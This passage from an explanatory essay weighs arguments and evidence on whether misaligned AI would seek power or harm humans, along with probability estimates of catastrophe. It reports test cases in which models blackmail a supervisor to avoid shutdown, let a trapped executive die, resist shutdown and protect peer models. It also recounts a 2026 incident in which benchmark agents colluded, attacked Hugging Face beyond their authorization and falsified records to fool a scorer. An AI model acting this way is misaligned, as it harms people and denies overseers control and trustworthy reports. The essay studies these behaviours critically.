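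His critics reply that an AI could obey the law while weak, build up money and trust, and then break the law once nobody could punish it. Several AI systems could also agree to take everything from humans and divide it among themselves. Barnett doubts that all AI systems would unite against all humans. But they could respect one another's property without respecting ours. European settlers in North America enforced property law among themselves while taking land from Native people, even though the settlers belonged to rival empires and some had Native allies.

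Another argument for peace comes from evolutionary biology and game theory. Species with conflicting interests often cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. People could probably wipe out jellyfish, but swimming elsewhere is easier. On this view, misaligned AGI would most likely cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them. Greater ability would make it easier for the AI to kill people, but also easier to avoid them, so killing would not become more likely.

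That last step doesn't follow. Suppose an AI would gain 20 units of resources by getting rid of people but use 100 to do it, while avoiding them would use 10. It should avoid them. If greater ability cuts the resources needed for both options a hundredfold, getting rid of people uses 1 unit and still gains 20, so it becomes the better choice for an AI that doesn't care about people. Proponents of the biological argument do accept that indifference can be deadly, as it has been for many rainforest species.

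We also can't tell from a list of peaceful species which of them humans resemble. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) use ecology differently in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, deriving three indicators of AI risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems.

### When the balance of power shifts

These arguments for peace are strongest when the AI would lose a lot by fighting. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% on average from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%.

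Suppose the AI's chance of winning gradually rises to 90%. It can now expect 72% of resources from fighting (90% of the 80% that a war would leave), and humans can expect 8%. A deal is still possible, but it would leave humans with between 8% and 28%. If the AI were almost certain to win and a war would destroy only 1% of resources, humans could hope for little more than 1%. They might still live well on that, since keeping people alive would probably take a far smaller share of what the AI could eventually use.

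If people see this coming, the danger comes earlier. Fighting while the chances are even would give them 40% on average, while waiting would give them at most 28%. The AI could promise not to demand more once it was stronger, but nobody could enforce the promise. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap, after the ancient historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. An AI that expected people to think this way would have a reason to attack first or hide its growing strength.

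Salib and Goldstein think the gains from trade can prevent this. In the example, trade would have to make the economy at least 43% larger than it would otherwise be, the point at which 28% of the larger economy is worth as much as 40% of the smaller one. Growth that large may be realistic if AI systems are making people rich, but people would have to believe in it before the balance shifted.

Trade would offer much less protection if the AI's abilities grew suddenly. An AI that expected to become overwhelmingly strong within weeks would have little reason to risk a fight now, and little reason to keep its bargains once it was that strong. Barnett thinks the case for takeover depends on a jump like this, from near helplessness to near omnipotence. His critics disagree, because an AI could also wait while its abilities grew slowly. Slow growth would still give people more time to notice a problem,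 and would make it more likely that several AI systems of similar strength kept one another in check.

Contracts would not restrain an AI that could defeat humans while losing almost nothing and had no use for human work. If the first AI systems that people considered for rights were that powerful, Salib and Goldstein write, "We are dead either way." To stop weaker systems from becoming that powerful, Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to improve or copy themselves freely, and would require them to disclose information to regulators.

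They admit that property rights might give a moderately powerful AI the time and money to become unbeatable. They answer that, without rights, it would attack anyway, so rights would at worst delay the conflict. But that answer relies on their model of a world without rights. If Barnett is right that such an AI would mostly keep the peace even without rights, giving it property could increase the danger.

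### Needing people to keep the machines running

Another reason for an AI not to kill everyone early is that it might soon stop working without people to maintain its hardware. *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI*, by someone who worked on Google's data-centre hardware, points out that computers break down all the time. Keeping them running takes technicians, power plants, chip factories and suppliers all over the world. An AI that suddenly killed everyone would lose all of these, and then its own hardware would fail. It might also keep people as insurance against a disaster that destroyed computers but left humans alive.

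The author concludes that if AGI arrives by 2070, the chance of existential catastrophe from losing control of it is about 5%. The Future Fund, which was offering a prize for arguments about such estimates, had put it at 15%. The essay doesn't show how the reasons add up to 5%, and its strongest point applies only to sudden extinction. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had objected to an earlier version on these grounds, saying that the argument did not rule out "gradually automating away all humans". The author agrees that this could happen, but imagines people merging with machines over a century or so, and would welcome that. A commenter asked why the AI would replace us with better versions of ourselves instead of robots that did what it wanted.

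AI's dependence on humans would end once machines could do all the necessary work. Robots would have to repair data centres, run power plants, mine and refine materials, make new chips, and build and repair other robots. The essay suggests watching for a fully automated data centre that can keep running without the global supply chain.

But an AI might not have to wait until it could replace the whole world economy. It would need only the parts that kept its own computers going, and it could run on spare parts while it built the rest. A commenter on the essay thinks stored drives and extra copies of data might keep a system going for a decade without maintenance. Chips are the hardest parts to make, but they also tend to outlast fans and spinning disks. If an AI had spare parts for ten years, killing everyone would be self-defeating if it needed twenty years to build the missing industry,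 but not if it needed only five. An AI might also accept some risk of breaking down if it thought people were about to switch it off or build a rival.

Until then, an AI's dependence on people does more to protect their lives than to protect their freedom. An AI that relies on technicians needs them to keep working, but not to be in charge. It might not have to force people to build the machines that replace them, since companies already want labour-saving robots.

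### Whether an AI could kill everyone at all

In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research organization known for its work on national security, examined whether AI could cause human extinction if it tried. Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team considered three scenarios, in which AI contributed to extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or malicious geoengineering (deliberately damaging the climate).

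RAND researchers concluded that extinction was possible but extremely difficult to bring about, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. Pandemics were a bigger threat than the other two threats they examined. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that AI was unlikely at the time to wipe out humanity on its own, but could still cause great devastation if people programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. The researchers recommended stronger safety measures, but not an end to AI research.

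The dependence argument adds to the difficulty, since an AI trying to kill the last survivors would also have to keep itself running as society collapsed. But the conditions in the study may be easier to meet than they sound, because people have commercial and military reasons to give AI systems access and authority, and a capable system might gain them without permission.

An AI could also win without killing everyone, by doing enough damage to end organized resistance. A comment under *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to the study, argues that killing the survivors would then be easy, because whoever controls a population can do what they like with it and an AI that stayed in control would have billions of years to act. RAND's conclusion therefore applies mainly to the 5% chance that Greenblatt gives to extinction from the takeover itself, and has little bearing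 on his 15% for industrial expansion, which would kill people after they had lost.

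## What tests and incidents with real models show

While RAND's researchers studied what an AI could do if it tried to kill everyone, others have tested what existing models choose when harming someone would help them reach a goal. These researchers usually put a model in an invented situation, repeat the test many times, and count how often the model takes the harmful option. The results bear on two disputed steps in the argument: whether AI systems seek survival and resources as means to their goals, and whether they would accept human deaths to get them.

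### Blackmail and a trapped executive

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known of these studies. In its main scenario, a model can read a fictional company's emails. Claude 4 could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor called off the shutdown (Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). Anthropic ran the scenario on 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the supervisor in 96% of runs.

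Another version tested whether models would let someone die. The executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert that would have brought help. Most of the models cancelled the alert in at least some runs. Telling the models not to endanger people made harmful choices less common but did not eliminate them. Anthropic called this version extremely contrived and said it had not seen any deployed model behave this way.

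The blackmail scenario was contrived too. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out that Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material that the story put strong pressure on the model and ruled out other ways of reaching its goal. So the study shows that safety training in 2025 did not reliably stop models from choosing someone's death when a story made it useful. It doesn't measure how often a model would make that choice in ordinary work, where it could nearly always do something else.

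A model may also behave differently when a scenario is obviously invented. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in about 7% of runs where it wrote that it was being tested. Tests might therefore understate the danger. But the experiment didn't control what the model believed, so this doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference.

### Shutdown and unclear instructions

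In a simpler test with no victim, Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which they had to request one at a time. Partway through, each model saw a message that its next request would shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it managed to keep answering problems anyway. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

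Nobody had told these models to allow the shutdown. When the user's message told them to, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs when the message said that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under a version of that message. Palisade also varied where it placed its instructions, which may explain the different results. Its researchers suggested survival behaviour and unclear instructions as possible causes of the resistance, but said that these could not fully explain it.

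Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes a similar experiment, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suspected that the model was trying to finish its maths problems and that it was unclear which instruction took priority. They counted the model as compliant only if it requested the next problem straight away, so even stopping to save its answers counted as a failure.

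| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| An instruction to allow shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| A clearer instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

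The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini. When Gemini failed to comply, it often wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. The researchers concluded that the test offers little evidence of a survival drive. They saw it as a warning about accidents, in which unclear instructions lead a model to cause harm that neither it nor the user intended.

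A commenter on the post argued that this was still instrumental convergence, because the model had inferred that a shutdown would stop it finishing its task and had acted on that. In the commenter's view, clear instructions prevented this because the model currently gives them priority over finishing the task, but developers can't write an instruction against every harmful action that might one day be useful. One of the researchers replied that a model may avoid shutdown because it has a particular task to finish, or because it has learned in training to preserve itself whenever it can. He thought the first explanation was enough to account for the results and no longer counted the experiment as evidence for the second.

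The coffee robot from the start of the argument guards its off switch only until it has delivered the coffee, because after that it has no reason to. Gemini likewise complied every time once it had handed in its answers. DeepMind's results are therefore evidence against these models having survival as a final goal, but the power-seeking argument never assumed that they do. The results also fit the other half of the example, in which a robot leaves the switch alone if it values doing so highly enough, since a clear instruction got these models to comply.

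Thorstad accepts that future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations unless developers intervene. But he argues that Palisade's study is little evidence about situations where a system's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. His reasons are that finishing a maths quiz harms nobody, that this was one study of one task, and that most of the resistance came from Grok 4 once the instructions were clear. The first reason seems the most important, because a model that continues a quiz after a shutdown warning might still stop at once if it were about to hurt people. The version with the trapped executive is some evidence against that, but it relies on the kind of story that Summerfield and colleagues distrust.

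### The comparison with talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They compare research on AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Several researchers believed that apes had begun to use language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded all his team's sessions with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realizing it.

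They see similar mistakes in work on AI, starting with a reliance on anecdotes. In one of the most repeated, GPT-4 supposedly hired a worker on TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind so that he would solve a test meant to keep out bots. Retellings seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

Many studies also lack a comparison that could rule out a simpler explanation. In one study of sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do, researchers told models to answer certain questions wrongly, and the models did. This may show only that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing conflicts between goals with a harmless story. For example, researchers could tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavered, no one would see it as a threat to humanity, even though the conflict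 has the same structure as those in many shutdown tests.

Their last complaint is about language. Papers say that a model "pretends" or is "willing" to do harm, although the same model can play many characters, and playing a gangster doesn't make an actor violent. This is a fair objection to conclusions about what a model is really like. It is less reassuring about what a model will do, because a model connected to a company's computers can do real damage while playing a role.

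Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments on scheming, but they don't claim that it is impossible or even unlikely in future models. DeepMind's shutdown study is close to what they ask for, since it changed one thing at a time and included a condition without any conflict. The result made survival drives look less likely in that setting. A different result, such as Gemini starting to resist when it learned that it would be wiped, would have made them look more likely.

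### Newer models and the effect of training

In 2026 tests by researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, AI models protected one another (Fortune, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had previously worked well together. Gemini 3 Pro's behavior was the most extreme overall.

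A Google DeepMind team found that scheming for self-preservation almost vanished in its tests when the instructions did not stress how important the goal was. The team added that companies almost never stress goals this way in practice. But Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley work, told Fortune that her instructions had not stressed goals. If so, DeepMind's explanation doesn't account for her results. Instrumental convergence doesn't obviously explain them either, because it predicts that an agent will protect itself or whatever else serves its goal, and the survival of a model it once worked with may not serve that goal. The models might be copying the loyalty described in the human writing they were trained on.

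All these tests compare finished models, but *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. It used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks that invite a model to evade shutdown, copy itself, hack computers, hide unwanted behaviour, fake good behaviour or deceive people. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer contained reasoning of this kind.

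OLMo was trained first to imitate example answers, then to produce answers people prefer, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. If reinforcement learning pushes models towards seeking power, the effect should appear in the last stage.

| Point in training | Tasks with instrumental reasoning (of 76) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25% |
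| After learning preferences | 29 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22% |
| Final model | 9 | 12% |

The rate rose early in the last stage and then fell below where it had started. In preliminary results for a larger version of the model, the rate also fell, from 36% after imitation to 22% at the end. Alparslan and colleagues found that the menacing wording of some tasks did not explain the pattern.

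The scoring is less reliable. At the peak, a second AI judge agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers, hardly better than chance, since GPT-4o flagged nearly half of them. At the end the two agreed on 88%, but a second judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with GPT-4o just as often. The study also measures what a model writes, which may not match any goal it has.

Even so, the result counts against the view that more reinforcement learning must mean more power-seeking. A defender of that view could answer that rewarding correct sums is very different from the training Cotra imagined for Alex, which rewarded long, open-ended projects. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that their kind of training may narrow a model towards answers that pass the check, without creating open-ended pressure to gain power.

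### What the agents in the July attack were after

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened during a test, but nobody had written a story to tempt the models. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent has to break into software through one particular weakness and bring back a string of data, called a flag, as proof. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents were trying to achieve.

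Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt joined them from Redwood Research. Cotra and Greenblatt had long warned about AI takeover, so they were not neutral. But they had access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, far more than most outside critics had.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible because their target could not be breached through the weakness they had to use. Within hours the group had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But the agents believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they looked for ways to deceive or tamper with it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the scorer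 worked.

OpenAI had not set up the check that the agents had treated as a risk. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents could have cheated successfully with the flags they already had.

An AI model sorted the reasons that 100 agents gave around the time they joined the attack. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
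| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure for the group | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check this sorting in detail, but they found clear evidence that agents knew the attack was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Such remarks rarely changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part, and another carried on but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third wanted to email a real researcher to ask for data access, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulating a person. A scan of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a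 human, but none that alerted one.

Agents also falsified parts of the record of their actions in about 7% of the cases examined. The falsifications investigators saw were small trials, and the agents' reasoning was about fooling the scorer. Agents very rarely wrote about hiding from people.

It is harder to say how far the agents sought to survive. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own attempt so that others could learn from the result. Several of these agents thought they had already lost any chance of passing, so they had little reason to protect their attempt. But others gave up a real chance of passing, or spent effort on problems that were not theirs, and wrote that they wanted to help their "peers". These agents put the group's success ahead of their own, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do.

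Scientific American reported that the damage disclosed early on was limited. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. They could not run new experiments on the main model involved, which was unreleased. They also left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI had been testing.

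### Bad task design or instrumental convergence

Several commentators blame the people who set up the test. Before METR published its findings, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that ExploitGym systems are meant to get round restrictions and break into servers. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, he writes that the incident shows how unpredictable language models are and that there was no rogue agent. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, points to serious technical blunders, including flaws in the supposedly isolated environment. She thinks talk of scheming machines keeps people from scrutinizing these blunders, and that OpenAI needs a better reward function.

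A related view is that the models misbehaved but their aims were harmless. In *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, ndurner relays a distinction between misalignment about means and misalignment about ends. On this view, the models used forbidden means to pursue the goal they had been given and had no other goals. The researcher Herbie Bradley adds that reward hacking, earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, doesn't imply the more dangerous properties of instrumental convergence.

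But using forbidden means for an ordinary end is very close to what the power-seeking argument predicts. The coffee robot's goal was ordinary too. The agents in July sought information, credentials and influence over the scorer because these would help them pass a test, and most would have had no use for them otherwise. Their attempts to tamper with the scorer look like a small, clumsy version of what Cotra feared from Alex.

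Bad design explains much of this attack, which probably would not have happened with solvable tasks and proper isolation. Bad design explains less about why agents continued after writing that Hugging Face was out of bounds. DeepMind could remove Gemini's resistance by making the instructions clearer, but these agents seem to have understood what they were not supposed to do. Improving the reward function, as Dooms suggests, might well help. Proponents of the argument would agree, but add that nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that a much more capable system could not exploit. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

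The attack is weaker evidence for the general thesis than it may look. The thesis is about agents with very different final goals. These agents had different targets but nearly the same goal, a passing score, and they were sharing ideas, so it is not surprising that they agreed on what would be useful. They also seem to have sought nothing beyond the benchmark, so in Thorstad's terms this was goal pursuit but far from catastrophic goal pursuit.

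Grace's argument that short-term goals give a system little reason to take over looks less reassuring after July. Some of these agents passed on their findings as their own runs were ending, though nobody had asked them to plan that far ahead. Others took up the work, so a project could outlast any agent in it.

The attack was not the only case of its kind. METR has counted 44 cases in which leading companies' agents defied what users wanted, escaped from tests or falsified results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count shows that the behaviour recurs, but calculating a rate would also require the number of times that agents did similar work and behaved properly.

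### Deaths linked to AI so far

None of the agents in July had anything to gain from killing someone. To find out how AI has contributed to real deaths, Lauri Tuovinen of the University of Oulu searched three public databases of AI incidents in 2025. Tuovinen, in *Death by AI*, sorts the fatal and nearly fatal cases into five groups:

| Group | What happened |
|---|---|
| Robots | More than 50 incidents, including well over 30 with self-driving or partly self-driving cars and about 15 with military systems |
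| Essential services | Systems for policing, health care or welfare failed the people they were meant to protect |
| Hazardous guidance | People died after following navigation directions; chatbots gave unsafe information |
| Recommendations | Social media promoted content that allegedly contributed to suicides, fatal accidents and two terrorists' radicalization |
| Conversational agents | Chatbots encouraged violence or self-harm, with two suspected links to suicide |

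The figure for robots overstates AI's role. Many of the machines ran on ordinary programming or were controlled by a human, and in many of the Tesla crashes it is unclear whether the automated driving was on. Humans decided to fire in almost all the military cases. The two possible exceptions involved drones in Libya and Ukraine, but those drones were designed to kill.

Tuovinen calls the survey tentative. One person did the sorting, and the databases depend heavily on press reports and public submissions. They also stop well before the agents of 2026. None of the groups consists of systems that killed people to gain resources or avoid being switched off. We would expect this whether or not the power-seeking argument is right, because the systems in these databases had little to gain from a death and little ability to plan one.

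The recommendation systems come closest to the indifference that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Companies build them largely to hold people's attention, and a system that measures only attention doesn't take into account whether a video endangers the person watching it. But, as Tuovinen warns, a handful of reports is not enough to prove that the algorithms caused the deaths.

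## Estimating the probability by multiplying steps

Tests and incidents can make a single step of the argument look more or less likely, but they don't give the probability that every step holds. The usual way to estimate that is to list the steps, estimate how likely each would be if the earlier ones had happened, and multiply. For example, if there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow and a 20% chance that rain would stop the match, there is a 10% chance that rain will stop the match. The 20% has to be the chance on a rainy day, not on an average day.

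### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first made public in April 2021. Carlsmith asks whether what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware) will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand fairly accurately what they could do with power over people.

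| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of them seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
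| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. He argues at length only for the middle four premises. The 65% comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which he doesn't defend in his report, and he says he hasn't thought very much about the last premise. He would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise, such as one caused by a system somebody built out of scientific curiosity.

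In May 2022, he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He announced the change in a note but didn't say there which premises had become more likely. Raising both of his 40% figures to 56% would have been enough to bring the estimate above 10%.

### How far one premise moves the result

Carlsmith's figures are guesses, so any of them could be wrong. The next table shows how the overall probability changes when one premise's probability is 20 percentage points lower or higher (capped at 100%) and the others stay the same.

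| Premise changed | Result if lower | Result if higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (45% or 85%) | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| 2 (60% or 100%) | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| 3 (20% or 60%) | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| 4 (45% or 85%) | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| 5 (20% or 60%) | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| 6 (75% or 100%) | 4.1% | 5.4% |

Changing a low probability affects the result more than changing a high one by the same number of percentage points. Raising a step from 40% to 60% multiplies the result by 1.5, while raising one from 80% to 100% multiplies it by only 1.25. No single change moves the result far from 5%, but changing all six steps together gives anything from 0.4% to 26%. Carlsmith got a range of about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values of his own. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

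Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked other people to review the report and give their own figures. Twelve of them agreed to make their figures public, and their overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Twenty-one superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on shorter-term questions, later did the same exercise. Here are five of the twelve reviewers, with the superforecasters' medians from May 2023:

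| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

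Splitting up the estimate lets you see where people disagree. Thorstad thought APS systems more likely to be possible by 2070 than Carlsmith did, and was slightly more confident that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. His total is over 200,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's, mainly because he thought it extremely unlikely that safe systems would be much harder to build, or that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into permanent disempowerment. The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and the last three much lower ones.

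The probabilities assigned to the premises can also go out of date quickly. Aschenbrenner gave APS systems a 25% chance of becoming feasible by 2070. By 2024, he expected transformative AI in 2027, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026). If he had become certain of the first premise and changed nothing else, his overall estimate would have risen from 0.5% to about 2%.

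Two of the totals don't match the product of the figures in their rows. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, while the median of their overall estimates was 1%. The second gap may not reflect any inconsistency, because medians needn't multiply to the overall median even if each forecaster is consistent. Kokotajlo's gap is harder to explain that way, and one of his complaints was that multiplying steps like this gives answers that are too low.

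### Why long chains give low numbers

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or 1 in 64 for all six. By late March 2016, Trump had got through four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of getting through the last two, but his chance on prediction markets was 75%.

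Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. The Alignment Forum's *Multiple stage fallacy* allows that 2% might have been a reasonable forecast in advance. Silver probably erred in thinking that a candidate who had won the first four stages would still have only an even chance at each remaining stage.

Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) reproduces Yudkowsky's three objections to estimating a probability by multiplying stages. First, people don't change their minds enough when they merely imagine that the early stages have happened. Second, they often overlook other ways to reach a stage. Third, they prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Yudkowsky recommends never using the method.

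Soares made the same charge against Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He argued that someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each premise about 50%, so multiplying six premises gives about 1.6% and multiplying three gives 12.5%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. For a three-premise version, Soares gave probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall. With all six premises, he got 69%. He had expected a drop, and took the lower figure as a sign that he was making the mistake too.

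Carlsmith tried to guard against this with the three-premise version. He gave 65% to APS systems becoming feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the unsafe ones causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, almost the same as in the long version, although by Soares's rule of thumb it should have more than doubled. But this is a weak test, since Carlsmith had already worked out the long version and was trying to keep his figures consistent.

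Soares also thinks Carlsmith should have multiplied the probabilities of the steps needed for survival rather than those needed for catastrophe, because there are many ways to fail and survival needs several things to go right. In his example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take the problem seriously and are competent at it. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5% and the chance of catastrophe is 77.5%. Soares made up the figures to show that the same cautious habits can produce a very high estimate of risk.

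Carlsmith answered that people might survive even if not all three conditions were met, since a field that wasn't very competent could still solve an easy problem. His own chain has the same weakness, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of his six premises were false, but he doubts that such cases make up close to half of the risk. He thinks some claims do require several things to happen, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and then get struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Forecasters have to judge how many separate uncertainties a claim involves, because they can't determine this by counting its premises.

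### Steps with a common cause

The chance that every step happens depends heavily on whether the steps are independent. Suppose a catastrophe needs three steps, each with a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 12.5%. Now suppose each step has a 90% chance if AI systems are hard to control and a 10% chance if they aren't, and that the two cases are equally likely. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all three is now 36.5%, the average of 72.9% (0.9³) and 0.1% (0.1³).

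Multiplying gives the same answer if the probability of each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If the first step happens, AI systems are much more likely to be hard to control, so the second step has an 82% chance and the third, if the second also happens, 89%. Leaving all three at 50% would underestimate the risk by nearly two-thirds.

Carlsmith's premises probably share some causes. Thorstad points out that leading arguments for premises 3 and 4 both rely on instrumental convergence, so someone who changes their mind about it should usually change both probabilities. Thorstad also states each premise without conditioning it on the earlier ones. That is fine for discussing them one at a time, but readers who assign probabilities to his version and multiply them would be treating the premises as independent.

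One step can also make the next less likely. Premise 4 involves at least a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times what Hurricane Katrina cost. Damage on that scale might frighten people into acting before premise 5 came true. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith imagined a rogue AI that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it. He thought this could lead to research bans, and even lead countries to threaten to bomb one another's computing centres.

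Soares agreed that a disaster like that might change people's minds, but doubted it would happen, because few AI systems could do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone. He expected people to waste any smaller warning, as he thought they had wasted COVID-19 as a warning about pandemics. If he is right on both points, premise 5 should be close to certain once premise 4 is true. Carlsmith found the comparison with pandemics fairly compelling, and was considering a higher figure for premise 5 because disasters on the two scales might be correlated.

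### Short chains and long lists of dangers

Using fewer steps can cause the opposite error. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* discusses an argument with only two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The second premise covers everything from whether such systems would seek power over people to whether they would kill them. Someone who gives it 50% because they have no idea whether it is true overlooks several steps that might not happen. Carlsmith gave this as a reason to keep splitting claims up when he discussed his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* with readers.

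You can also make a risk look large by listing many ways for it to happen. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes this as the reverse of the mistake Yudkowsky described. Suppose someone lists ten separate ways AI could destroy humanity and gives each a 5% chance, because anything lower feels overconfident. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 40%. If the true chance of each were 0.5%, the combined chance would be about 5%.

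### When each step is a range

So far each premise has had a single number, although nobody knows these numbers precisely. Alex Bates, who posts online as Froolow, replaced them with ranges in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a 2022 prize contest. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about steps much like Carlsmith's, and used the spread of their answers to represent uncertainty about each step. Most ways of averaging the answers directly gave a risk between 10% and 50%. Bates's best estimate was 1.6%, and he thought the risk was more likely than not below 3%. These figures leave out the probability that AGI will arrive by 2070, so they aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%.

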